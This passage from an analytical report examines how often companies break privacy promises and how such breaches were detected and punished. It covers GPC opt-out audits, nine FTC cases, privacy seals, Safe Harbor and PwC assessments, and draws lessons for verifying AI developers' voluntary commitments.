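The law had a clearer effect on what companies said. Of the covered companies' policies, 28.7% included a promise to honour GPC, compared with the 2.1% for Do Not Track. The promises were often unreliable. Dawoud and colleagues report that 39% of the covered sites that made this promise showed no reduction in targeting cookies when the signal was on. That figure is somewhat too high, because it covers only the 110 sites that set such cookies both with and without GPC, and so excludes sites where the cookies disappeared completely. Dividing the same 43 failures by all 151 sites that made the promise and had cookie data gives 28%, which is probably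 too low, since some of those sites may have had no targeting cookies to remove. The true share should lie between 28% and 39%.

This rate is a better guide to how well companies keep explicit promises than the app studies' headline rates, because it counts only companies that made the promise. It still does not measure proven breaches, because California does not forbid setting a cookie after an opt-out, and an advertiser may lawfully receive data if it acts only as a service provider. The contracts that would show whether an advertiser does so are private.

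Blocking trackers protected users much better than relying on companies to cooperate. The ad blocker uBlock Origin, which stops known trackers from loading, removed 83% of targeting cookies on covered sites and 93% on other sites.

### The webXray audit

In the best-known test of GPC, the privacy analysis firm webXray visited 7,634 popular websites in March 2026 from a home internet address in California, once with GPC on and once with it off. PPC Land (2026) reported that 55% of the sites set advertising cookies despite the signal. webXray put the "failure rates" at 86% for Google, 69% for Meta and 50% for Microsoft.

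The failure rate is the number of advertising cookies a company set with GPC on, divided by the number it set with GPC off. Google's 86% means it set 86 cookies with the signal on for every 100 with the signal off. It doesn't mean that Google tracked 86% of users or broke the law on 86% of sites.

According to the audit, Google's and Microsoft's servers received the signal and replied with an instruction to create an advertising cookie. Meta's standard tracking code, which website owners paste into their pages, did not check for the signal. webXray said two extra lines of code would fix this.

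All three companies objected. Google said the audit showed "a fundamental misunderstanding of how our products work" and that it honours opt-outs as the law requires. Microsoft told The Markup that when it receives the signal, it stops sharing the person's data with third parties for personalised advertising, but that it needs some cookies for operational purposes (*Websites break California privacy law at 'industrial scale,' survey finds*). Meta called the audit "a marketing ploy" and said that website operators are allowed to override GPC signals.

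None of the companies denied in these replies that the cookies appeared. Google and Microsoft in effect argued about what they do with the cookies afterwards, which no crawler can observe. Meta held the websites responsible, but its code, when installed as instructed, does not include a GPC check.

webXray also has a commercial interest in finding violations. It markets its software to lawyers looking for privacy violations to sue over, as Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* points out, and to companies that want to check themselves. Its founder, Timothy Libert, used to lead cookie compliance at Google, which gives him expertise and perhaps a grievance. The academic results make the general picture credible, since Dawoud and colleagues found that 59% of third-party targeting cookies on covered sites survived GPC. They do not confirm the rates for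 the three companies.

### Penalties for ignoring the signal

California announced its first GPC penalty in August 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million. The state had alleged that Sephora let outside companies collect data about its visitors in exchange for benefits, did not tell visitors that this was a sale, and ignored their GPC signals. The next GPC settlement in the Congressional Research Service's account came almost three years later, in July 2025. Healthline, a health information website, paid $1.55 million over allegations that, after people opted out, it kept telling advertisers which articles they had read.

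Disney paid $2.75 million in February 2026. It had accepted GPC signals, but the state said it applied each one only to the device and streaming service the person was using, even when the person had logged in and Disney could link the account to other devices. A crawler that checked Disney's opt-out string would probably have missed this. PPC Land lists three more opt-out penalties by April 2026, against Tractor Supply ($1.35 million), PlayOn Sports ($1.1 million) and Ford ($375,703).

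In September 2025, regulators in California, Colorado and Connecticut also announced a joint sweep, telling businesses that appeared to be ignoring GPC to comply. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2025) noted that earlier sweeps had produced dozens to hundreds of letters, and that the grace periods in which companies could fix a violation without penalty had expired in all three states. Aziz and Wilson ran their GPC crawl the month before the sweep, so their rates don't measure its effect.

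These six penalties total about $8.3 million over nearly four years. webXray counted 4,170 sites that set advertising cookies despite the signal. If all of them were breaking the law, the penalties would average about $2,000 per site. This is only a rough indication, because many of those sites may be acting lawfully, but a company weighing advertising revenue against the chance of a fine would have had little reason to worry.

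### How much the law explains

The legal duty is the most obvious reason GPC did better than Do Not Track, but by 2023 many websites had also bought consent software that could handle an opt-out signal as a setting, which made compliance easier. The researchers also measured different things. The 34% error rate for P3P refers to faulty code, while the 45% compliance rate for GPC refers to whether sites with a way to record opt-outs recorded them correctly. Those sites had already made some effort, so the rate across the whole web may be lower.

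Comparing how the same company treats visitors from different states avoids most of these problems. Wyden wrote that some companies honour GPC only when a visitor's internet address appears to be in a state that requires it. The company, the signal and the year are then the same, and only the legal duty differs. Three makers of consent software, Osano, Usercentrics and Transcend, told his office that they honour the signal from everyone, but many others let their customers ignore it where the law allows. Wyden did not say how many companies filter visitors by state, and the Congressional Research Service found no public information on whether particular companies do. Still, a company that does so is obeying the law rather than keeping a voluntary promise. The practice also means that crawlers with Californian addresses record companies at their most compliant.

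The law therefore probably caused much of the improvement, but without routine checks by regulators, about half of the testable sites still did not comply. It is unclear how many of those companies were refusing to comply and how many had made a mistake, and the remedy depends on which it was. Raptive corrected 192 sites without a fine once somebody told it about the bug, whereas Meta defended its code after webXray published the problem. Regular testing would probably be enough for companies like Raptive, but companies that dispute the duty would need larger or more frequent penalties. Regular testing should be easier to organise for AI commitments, which come from about twenty developers instead of many thousands of websites, provided that outsiders can observe the promised conduct as easily as they can observe a cookie.

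## Enforcement cases: who found broken privacy promises, how late, and at what cost

Researchers who test apps and websites from outside cannot see what a company does with data on its own servers, or whether anyone there knew about a broken promise. Regulators can often find out, because they can demand internal documents. In nine well-known US cases, the public typically learned of the violation about three years after it began, usually from journalists. Most of the companies paid no fine for a first offence. Google, Facebook and Twitter later paid fines for breaking privacy promises while already under an FTC order.

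An FTC complaint sets out what the agency has "reason to believe", and no court has tested most of these complaints. Companies nearly always settle without admitting anything. Google denied liability in the Safari case below. Flo still says that it shared only limited data to measure how its app performed, and that it settled to avoid the cost of a lawsuit.

### Nine cases

The detection lag in the table runs from the first month the promise was being broken to the month the public found out. "Order" means a consent order with no fine.

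| Company and promise | Breach began | Exposed | Who exposed it | Lag in months | Sanction | Repeat offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: to ask before using Gmail data for another purpose | Feb 2010 | Feb 2010 | Users | 0 | Order, 2011 | No |
| Google: no tracking cookie for Safari users on default settings | 2011 | Feb 2012 | Journalists | 13 at most | $22.5 million, 2012 | Yes |
| Google: no record of places visited once Location History is off | 2014 or earlier | Aug 2018 | Journalists | 44–55 | $391.5 million to 40 states, 2022 | Under an order, but no FTC charge |
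| Facebook: users can limit their posts to friends | Dec 2012 | Mar 2018 | An insider, through journalists | 63 | $5 billion, 2019 | Yes |
| Twitter: phone numbers are for account security | May 2013 | Oct 2019 | The company | 77 | $150 million, 2022 | Yes |
| Snapchat: messages disappear for good | Not dated | Not dated | A researcher warned the company | Unknown | Order, 2014 | No |
| Zoom: end-to-end encryption | June 2016 or earlier | Mar 2020 | Journalists | 45 | Order, 2020 | No |
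| Flo: no sharing of data on periods and pregnancy | Aug 2017 | Feb 2019 | Journalists | 18 | Order, 2021 | No |
| GoodRx: no sharing of health data with advertisers | 2017 or earlier | Feb 2020 | Journalists | 26–37 | $1.5 million, 2023 | No |

Three breaches can be dated only to a year. For Google's location records and GoodRx, the table gives the range of possible lags, and for Safari it gives the maximum. The FTC did not say in its announcement when Snapchat's false claims began, so the table gives no lag for Snapchat.

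### What investigators found inside Facebook and Twitter

The Facebook case centered on data about people's friends. Suppose a woman let only her friends see her posts, and one of those friends installed a quiz app. Facebook would let the app's developer collect her posts, birthday and photos, even though she had never used the app. She could stop this only through a separate setting on a page about apps, which a person who used no apps had little reason to open.

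The FTC called this practice deceptive in its first case against Facebook, which ended in an order finalized in August 2012. Around the time of the settlement, Facebook added a warning to its privacy page that friends could pass information to apps. About four months after the order took effect, it removed the warning and kept sharing the data, according to the Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019). The government called this "the very same conduct" that had led to the order.

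Facebook's staff knew about the problem. In September 2013 they audited a set of apps and found that one had made more than 450 million requests for data, about 33 times its number of monthly users. One employee wrote of being surprised that "we are giving out a lot here for no obvious reason". That year, the company considered cutting off data access for developers that spent less than $250,000 on mobile advertising with Facebook, while asking bigger spenders only to confirm that they needed the data.

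In April 2014 Facebook announced that apps would no longer get data about users' friends. It gave existing apps another year without telling users. After that year, it privately let more than two dozen developers keep getting the data, a few until June 2018. No outside test of Facebook's website could have revealed the advertising threshold or these private arrangements.

Twitter's users also could not see that it had broken its promise. From 2013, it asked them for a phone number or email address to protect their accounts, such as by helping them reset a password. It then let advertisers match those details against their own customer lists to aim ads at particular people. The FTC said more than 140 million users supplied the information. A user who received such an ad could not tell how the advertiser had found them.

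Twitter itself disclosed on 8 October 2019 that it "may have inadvertently" used phone numbers collected for security to target ads, a problem it said it had "recently discovered" (DW, *Twitter security phone numbers used for targeted ads*, 2019). Even accidental misuse could count as deception under Section 5 of the FTC Act, because Twitter had told users it collected the numbers for security and had not mentioned advertising.

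### Who exposed the breaches

Journalists exposed five of the nine breaches. Christopher Wylie, who had worked with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, exposed a sixth by telling The Observer how it had harvested millions of Facebook profiles. The Wall Street Journal exposed Flo without relying on a source, by intercepting the app's traffic much as researchers do when they test apps.

The developer of Flo, a period-tracking app, gave descriptive names to the user actions the app recorded. When a user entered the week of her pregnancy, the app logged an event called "R_PREGNANCY_WEEK_CHOSEN". Software in the app from Facebook and other companies collected these event names along with the phone's advertising ID. According to the FTC complaint *In the Matter of Flo Health, Inc.*, Flo had promised since August 2017 not to share such information. It stopped sending the data to Facebook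 the day after the Wall Street Journal reported the practice.

None of the nine cases began with a discovery by the FTC. Rohit Chopra, then one of its five commissioners, wrote in a dissent published with the FTC's *Zoom Video Communications, Inc.; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (2020) that many of the agency's cases resulted from press coverage of technical experts' work. He wanted the FTC to hire more technologists and examine the dominant products before something went wrong. The FTC may find more breaches itself in cases that get less attention, so these nine cases could overstate how much it depends on the press.

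Publicity also seems to have stopped breaches faster than enforcement did. Google changed Buzz, a social network built into Gmail, after thousands of users complained that it could reveal whom they emailed most. Zoom said it had already fixed the problems by the time it settled. A private warning to Snapchat was less effective. A security researcher told the company that people could use other apps to keep its "disappearing" messages, but the FTC charged that Snapchat continued to claim they disappeared.

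### How late the public found out

Eight of the cases have a lag, with a median of about three years (between 35 and 41 months).

Some of the dates are debatable. Flo began sending data to Facebook in June 2016, but the promises the FTC quoted date from August 2017. Counting from the earlier date would lengthen Flo's lag from 18 months to 32. Facebook's lag would shrink from 63 months to 36 if we counted The Guardian's first report on Cambridge Analytica, in December 2015, as the exposure, though that report received far less attention than the 2018 scandal. Either change leaves the median between about two and a half and three and a half years.

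Breaches that outsiders could observe came to light sooner. Gmail users saw Buzz on their screens, and in the Safari, Flo and GoodRx cases, an outsider could record the cookies or messages as they passed through a browser or phone. All four lags were about three years or less. The three longest lags with a definite length were Zoom's (45 months), Facebook's (63 months) and Twitter's (77 months), and each of these breaches depended on something that happened on the company's servers. Zoom, for instance, kept encryption keys that could have let it read customers' meetings, which true end-to-end encryption rules out.

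Outsiders may be able to see a breach for years before anyone looks closely or acts. In the Google location case, users could find the stored places in their own account records, but journalists took at least 44 months to report them. Secrecy also only partly explains the long lag in Facebook's case, because thousands of developers were using the data and the FTC had already charged the company over the same practice.

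The companies settled a median of about 20 months after exposure. The median time from the start of the breach to the sanction was about five years. Twitter's case took nine years, and by then the company was 11 years into its original 20-year order.

### What the penalties cost

Google paid a $22.5 million penalty for tracking people who used Apple's Safari browser after telling them that Safari's default settings would block its advertising cookie. Safari made an exception for certain temporary cookies, and Google used it to place one, which then let in Google's other advertising cookies. A Wall Street Journal article exposed this in February 2012, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. The penalty was the largest the FTC had ever obtained for a violation of one of its orders.

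Google's revenue that year was about $50.2 billion, so the record fine was 0.045% of revenue, or roughly four hours' worth. Facebook's $5 billion penalty was 7.1% of its 2019 revenue of about $70.7 billion, or 26 days' worth. FTC (2019) described it as almost 20 times larger than any earlier privacy or data security penalty in the world. Twitter's $150 million penalty was about 3% of its revenue in the year before the settlement, according to The Media Leader's *Twitter fined 3% of revenue by FTC over targeted ads deception*.

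Revenue shows whether a company can afford a fine, but the fine deters a breach only if it exceeds what the company expects to gain. Jon Leibowitz, the FTC's chairman in 2012, said that companies that broke their promises would pay "many times what it would have cost to comply". Twitter's figures cast doubt on that claim. It earned roughly $13 billion from advertising between 2014 and 2019. If the phone numbers and email addresses raised that revenue by slightly more than 1%, the gain equaled the fine. Nobody outside Twitter knows the true gain, but 1% is a modest effect for data that let advertisers find their own customers.

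A company considering a breach would also consider that it might never be caught. If it expects regulators to catch one breach in three, a $150 million fine has an expected cost of $50 million, and the company would not pay it for years. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's security chief from November 2020 to January 2022, told the Senate that a one-time fine of this size would not trouble a company as large as Twitter, according to The Record's *Twitter whistleblower testifies to Congress, calls for tech regulation reforms*.

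### Why a first offence is often free

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, so it usually only issues an order. The maximum fine for each later violation of the order was $16,000 when Google settled over Buzz in 2011, and $43,792 when Flo settled in 2021. The total can become very large if the government counts every affected user as a violation. GoodRx, a prescription discount site, paid a penalty for a first offence, but only because the FTC had a separate rule on health data breaches that allows fines.

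The FTC commissioners disagreed over whether to settle with Zoom without requiring it to pay money. The company had advertised stronger encryption than it provided since at least June 2016, and its daily users rose from 10 million to 300 million early in the pandemic. The three commissioners in the majority said the settlement would protect those users immediately, whereas a lawsuit over money would take a long time and probably fail. Commissioner Chopra objected that the settlement contained "no help for affected parties, no money". Small businesses that had paid for Zoom because of its security claims could not use the settlement to leave their contracts, and the order did not require Zoom to tell them that the claims were false.

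Chopra had the better argument on deterrence, because Zoom became the default choice for video calls during the alleged deception and the settlement let it keep everything it had gained. The majority may still have been right about what a court would have awarded.

In April 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the FTC's options further, ruling unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act does not authorise refunds for consumers. The section lets the agency ask a federal court for an injunction, and for decades the agency had used it to obtain refunds as well. The FTC can still seek refunds by a slower route, which requires it to win an administrative case and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Zoom and Flo both settled before the ruling, so it does not explain why they paid nothing.

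The FTC also has a small privacy staff. In 2019 it told Congress that about 40 of its employees worked full time on privacy and data security, while Britain's data protection regulator had about 500 staff. The FTC's privacy staff had to monitor existing orders as well as investigate new complaints.

### States, juries and European regulators

The largest recent sums have come from outside the FTC. In 2018 the Associated Press reported that Google kept storing people's movements after they turned off a setting called Location History. EPIC, the privacy group whose complaint had preceded the FTC's 2011 order against Google, asked the agency to decide whether Google had violated that order. The FTC replied that a review of Google's compliance was under way, according to EPIC's case page, *In re Google Buzz*. The FTC never brought a case over the location claims, but forty states did and settled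 for $391.5 million in 2022.

Texas sued separately and settled with Google in May 2025 for $1.375 billion, which also covered claims about private browsing and biometric data such as voiceprints. That is about 61 times the Safari fine but only 0.4% of the 2024 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google did not admit wrongdoing. State attorneys general can often seek penalties for a first deception, so the penalty a company risks depends partly on which official brings the case. State penalties can also be small. Disney, for example, paid California $2.75 million in 2026 over opt-out signals.

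In September 2025, a San Francisco jury ordered Google to pay about $425 million for collecting data from other companies' apps after users had switched off a setting called Web & App Activity. The case covered about 98 million people, so the award was a little over $4 each. The jury did not find that Google had acted with malice, and Google said it would appeal.

In August, the other jury found that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had violated California's wiretapping law by collecting data from Flo's users. The verdict settled liability and left damages for later. It is weaker evidence that Meta broke a promise, because Flo made the privacy promise and Meta's terms barred developers from sending health data. But it complicates the FTC's 2021 statement, in its complaint, that Facebook "did not know" the data included health information. The jury, which heard evidence from both sides, found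 that Meta had eavesdropped intentionally.

European regulators can fine a company for its first violation of data protection law, up to 4% of its worldwide yearly revenue for the most serious violations. Ireland's regulator imposed the largest such fine, €1.2 billion, on Meta in May 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. That was about 1% of Meta's revenue that year. Facebook's $5 billion settlement was larger in both money and share of revenue, so the main European advantage is that regulators can fine a company earlier, without waiting for it to break an order. Zatko testified that Twitter took inquiries from foreign regulators, including those in Europe, more seriously than the FTC's.

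Regulators can also reduce fines after announcing them. When the FTC compared Facebook's penalty with others in 2019, its list included a proposed British fine of $230 million against British Airways for a data breach. The British regulator reduced it to £20 million the following year. Most European cases also concern legal duties that apply to everyone, so they show how companies respond to legal requirements rather than how well they keep voluntary promises.

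### Whether FTC orders changed what companies did

The legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog gave the best-known defence of the FTC's approach in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014). Companies nearly always settle, so courts have decided few of these cases. Solove and Hartzog argued that privacy lawyers instead study the agency's complaints and settlements, much as they would court rulings, and advise clients accordingly. On this view, an order against one company matters mainly for its effect on other companies, even if the company under the order pays nothing.

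The FTC's orders grew more demanding. The FTC said its 2011 settlement with Google was its first to require a comprehensive privacy programme, with outside audits every two years for 20 years. Its 2019 order required Facebook to set up an independent privacy committee on its board, and required its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify compliance personally, with civil and criminal penalties for a false statement. The order also banned Facebook from using phone numbers collected for security to target advertising.

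Twitter's timing is slight evidence for Solove and Hartzog's argument. The FTC announced its charge against Facebook over security phone numbers on 24 July 2019. Twitter, which had been doing the same thing for six years, stopped by mid-September and told the public in October. Its lawyers may well have read the Facebook complaint and checked Twitter's own practices, though Twitter did not say how it discovered the problem.

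The repeat offences are evidence that the orders did not restrain the companies that signed them. Google's order became final in October 2011, but its Safari tracking continued into 2012. Facebook removed its warning about apps four months after its order took effect. Twitter began misusing security details 26 months after its order of March 2011. In 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had also violated its newer, stricter order. Meta disputed the allegation.

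Zatko made the broader accusation that Twitter had never complied with the 2011 order. His complaint became public on 23 August 2022, three months after the $150 million settlement, so it did not lead to that fine. He told senators that an internal study had found that Twitter understood the origin and purpose of only about 20% of the data it held. If he was right, the breach stayed hidden for more than 11 years, far longer than any in the table.

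Twitter replied that outside auditors had reported on its compliance and that Zatko had not been involved in that work (KTVZ, *How much trouble is Twitter in with regulators?*). Zatko said the reports were clean because regulators let companies "grade their own homework" (Hendrix 2022, *Transcript*). Facebook's outside assessor likewise failed to stop the conduct that cost the company $5 billion.

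The two readings can both be partly right, because Solove and Hartzog's argument is mostly about companies that have not been charged, while the repeat offences involve companies that have. Lawyers at an uncharged company can remove a risky sentence from a policy or drop a minor practice with little loss to the business. The three repeat offenders all depended on advertising revenue, and each time the forbidden conduct helped them sell advertising or keep the advertisers and developers who paid for it. An order that carried no fine and relied on an assessor paid by the company gave them only a weak reason to stop.

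Smaller companies have a better record. By the end of 2025 the FTC had announced no penalty against Snapchat, Zoom or Flo for violating their orders. The orders may have worked, the companies may have had less to gain from a second breach, or nobody may have found one yet. Breaches can take several years to detect, so one could plausibly have gone unnoticed, particularly at Flo, whose order dates from 2021.

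### Why these cases cannot give a base rate

The table includes only companies that the government or the press said had broken a promise. Estimating how often companies break promises would also require counting the promises they kept. Suppose the FTC brings ten cases and catches one breach in ten, so that companies broke 100 promises. Those same ten cases would be consistent with a failure rate of 50% if companies had made 200 comparable promises, or 1% if they had made 10,000.

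The FTC also chooses its cases. It has reason to prefer those involving large companies, sensitive data and explicit false statements, which are easier to prove than a vague phrase. If no journalist reports an obscure company's broken promise, the FTC may never hear of it. Selection also affects the record of repeat offences. Three of the most powerful companies under FTC privacy orders offended again, but dozens of other companies are under such orders, and the agency watches the famous ones more closely. The app and browser studies are better sources for estimating how often promises are broken, because their samples were chosen before anyone knew who would fail.

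The detection lags have a similar bias. Breaches that nobody has discovered have no recorded lag, so the longest-hidden ones are missing and the true median is probably more than three years. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because longer breaches affect more people and make more attractive cases for regulators. The first bias is likely to be larger, because regulators can only choose among breaches that somebody has already found.

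Even the three-year figure limits what the public can conclude from a clean record. The first White House AI commitments date from July 2023, 41 months before December 2026. Four of the eight dated privacy breaches became public within 41 months. If breaches of AI commitments surface at the same pace, one that began in the first month would have about an even chance of being public by then, and one that began in 2025 would more likely than not still be hidden.

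## Seals, audits and technical proofs: which checks on privacy promises worked

In the enforcement cases, the public usually learned of a broken promise only when a journalist or an insider exposed it. Regular outside checks should find breaches sooner. Many companies have paid outside firms to certify or assess their privacy practices, and a few have published evidence that anyone can test with a computer. The paid firms often approved companies that did not deserve it. A field experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that the way companies choose and pay their checkers is a large part of the problem. Certificate Transparency, one of the technical checks, has exposed serious misconduct, in one case within four days.

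The schemes differ in who pays the checker, what the checker may see, what the public can read, and what happens when a company fails the check. These differences explain much of why some schemes worked and others didn't.

### TRUSTe: a seal that attracted the wrong websites

A website operator paid up to $7,999 a year for the TRUSTe privacy seal and largely assessed its own practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether the seal helped people find trustworthy sites. He compared TRUSTe's January 2006 member list with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software gave each web form its own email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware.

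Among roughly half a million of the most popular websites, 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal (50 of 924) were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5% of those without one.

Edelman attributed the result to adverse selection, in which an offer mainly attracts the customers a seller least wants because the seller cannot tell them from the others. A famous shop gains little from a privacy seal because its customers already trust it, while a company that distributes spyware may gain a lot. If the certifier hardly checks applicants, the seal costs both companies the same, so the spyware company has more reason to buy it.

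A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, against 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal.

The share of untrustworthy sites among TRUSTe's members grew over time. Its founding members were mostly reputable companies that hoped to avoid regulation, and none of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy. By January 2006, 3.4% of its 1,554 members were untrustworthy, including less popular sites. Edelman had no ratings from the 1990s and used later ones instead. Users who remembered the early members may have kept trusting the seal after it no longer deserved it.

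In reply to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants did not earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. This is a weak defence, because turning applicants away helps only if they are the untrustworthy ones. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor measured things TRUSTe did not regulate. A site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules or its own privacy policy. The study therefore shows that the seal was a poor guide for users, but not how many members broke their privacy promises. A second objection is that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

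The paper also contains more direct evidence on enforcement. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onward and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It had revoked two seals in ten years. In 2004 it investigated Gratis Internet, which offered free gifts, and cleared it. A later lawsuit by New York's attorney general revealed that Gratis had violated its privacy policy by selling the details of 7.2 million users.

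BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, offered a stricter seal at about the same price. It accepted only members of a local bureau with a satisfactory complaints record, and it examined applications in detail. Of its 287 certified sites in the sample, 3 (1.0%) were untrustworthy. These numbers are too small to show that its members were better than average, but they were clearly better than TRUSTe's. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications, issued only 631 privacy certificates, and eventually closed the programme to new applicants. Companies had little reason to wait for its seal when they could get a better-known one with less trouble.

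TRUSTe also broke its own public promise to recheck every certified company each year. The FTC alleged in November 2014 that it had skipped more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and January 2013. The agency's final order forbids TRUSTe to misrepresent how it certifies companies (FTC, 2015). TRUSTe paid $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed review. Its chief executive called the problems isolated and said it had carried out most of its reviews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). Even if he was right, users could not tell which certified companies TRUSTe had rechecked.

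### Safe Harbor: a public list that nobody verified

European law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries with weaker privacy protection. From 2000, a US company could receive personal data from Europe under an agreement called Safe Harbor if it publicly declared that it followed seven privacy principles and renewed the declaration every year. The US Department of Commerce kept the list of members, but the companies certified themselves.

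In *The US Safe Harbor*, Connolly (2008) checked every entry on the list against part of one principle, on enforcement and complaint handling. The table shows how many organisations remained after each group of tests.

| Test | Organisations left |
|---|---|
| Entry on the list | 1,597 |
| Current member that handles European data, counted once | 1,109 |
| Privacy policy can be reached and mentions Safe Harbor | 925 |
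| Policy gives information on an independent body for complaints | 646 |
| That body is affordable | 539 |
| Claims about seals and complaint bodies are true, and the policy is openly available online | 348 |

The 348 members that passed were 22% of the entries but 31% of the current members. The second figure is fairer, because a company that had left the scheme no longer made any promise through the list. The result also depends on what Connolly considered affordable. A complaint to the American Arbitration Association cost at least $1,430, including its fee and the four-hour minimum charge. Few people would pay that over a misused email address, but a company that chose the association had still named a complaints body. Without the affordability test, at most 455 members would have passed, or 41%.

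Connolly did not check the other six principles or how the companies handled data, so full compliance was probably lower than 31%. Of the 348 companies, only 54 had applied Safe Harbor to all the personal data they received.

Another 206 organisations claimed on their websites to be members when they were not, and 112 had done so for more than a year. Private certifiers had vouched for the membership of 36 of the 206. TRUSTe alone had certified 26 companies that were missing from the current list. It could have found these errors on a free public website, so lack of access does not explain why it missed them.

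Publishing the Safe Harbor membership list allowed Connolly's small consultancy, Galexia, to check the whole scheme, but it did not make anyone fix the problems. European Commission reviews in 2002 and 2004 had already found missing or incomplete privacy policies. In 2008 Connolly saw no sign that US authorities had acted on any of the false membership claims. The FTC brought its first Safe Harbor cases the following year. In 2013 Galexia told the European Parliament that compliance had improved somewhat but that false claims remained common. The EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015, mainly because of US government surveillance.

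### Facebook's clean report

The assessments the FTC ordered should have been much stronger than a seal. The FTC's 2012 order against Facebook required an outside firm to examine the company's privacy programme every two years. David Vladeck, who then led the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said auditors would make sure Google and Facebook were keeping the promises in their privacy policies.

Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to audit its privacy controls. PwC's report for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that the controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to EPIC (2018), which obtained a redacted copy. By then the data of 87 million Facebook users had reached Cambridge Analytica. The developer of a quiz app had collected the data in 2014 and sold it. Facebook learned of the sale in late 2015, as Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy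 policies in 2017* (2018) points out, so it knew about the misuse during the period PwC's report covered.

PwC used a method called attestation, which works roughly like this:

1. The company's managers write a set of statements, or assertions, about its privacy programme.
2. They list the controls, meaning the policies and procedures, that support each assertion.
3. The assessor looks for evidence that those controls exist and operate.
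4. The assessor gives an opinion on the programme as the managers defined it.

Facebook's programme had nine assertions and 61 controls, according to a letter to the FTC released by EPIC (2018). An assessor who checks against such a list can confirm every control and still miss a leak that none of them covers.

Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, found the same weakness in Google's assessments. They covered seven points, such as whether Google had a written privacy programme and employees who worked on it. Gray uses passwords to show how an assessment differs from an audit. An assessor checks that the company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while an auditor tries to set a weak one and sees whether the system accepts it.

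Gray also found no sign in the published reports that the assessors had mapped where personal data went inside and outside the companies. Without such a map, it is hard to see how anyone could tell whether data had gone somewhere it shouldn't have. Google's first assessment covered the period of its Safari tracking, but the public version did not mention the tracking.

The companies also had a say in the standard the assessors applied. A company could change it from one assessment to the next, as Facebook did, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*. The assessor needed only a "reasonable basis" for its conclusions, and a written policy often counted as evidence.

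In 2016, two years before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Berkeley law professor Chris Hoofnagle warned that policymakers mistook assessments for rigorous audits. His article covered the assessments of Google and TRENDnet, a maker of internet-connected cameras, and its abstract appears in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC’s Privacy Assessments*. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the examiner in an audit uses criteria fixed in advance, whereas a company under assessment sets its own.

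FTC staff noticed some of the gaps. In emails obtained by EPIC (2018), they wrote that PwC's 2015 report did not show how Facebook had dealt with the companies it acquired, and they raised similar doubts about the 2017 report. Outsiders could not easily find such gaps, because the FTC withheld large parts of the reports as confidential business information. The FTC (2019) told a court that it had consulted Facebook and PwC about what to withhold. The redactions hid how thorough the assessor's testing was, as well as security details that a company may have good reason to keep private.

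PwC has a partial defence. The order asked for an opinion on Facebook's privacy programme, and the firm gave one. Gray worked from redacted documents, so PwC may have done more testing than the public versions show. But the FTC's 2019 order against Facebook suggests that the agency accepted much of the criticism. It requires the assessor to gather and test its own evidence instead of relying mainly on statements by Facebook's managers. The FTC can also approve or remove the assessor, though Facebook still pays for the work.

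Ireland's data protection regulator, a more independent examiner, had already obtained more from Facebook. Gray notes that the regulator reviewed the company in 2011 and 2012 and required it to make 45 specific changes.

### A controlled experiment on auditors in Gujarat

These cases cannot show how much it mattered who paid, because TRUSTe and PwC might have done no better if someone else had paid them. The best controlled evidence comes from pollution audits, where researchers changed how auditors worked at some industrial plants but not others.

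In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor, who was supposed to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and risked losing their licence for a false report, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

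Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee, averaging 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the measurements.
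3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these back-checks more closely earned more.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with what the engineers found at the same plants soon afterwards.

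Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They put 93% of plants below the limit for airborne dust and soot, but the back-checks found 59% of plants above it. Most of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to draw attention than very low ones.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants they audited under the new one, so more honest people taking the jobs cannot explain all of the drop.

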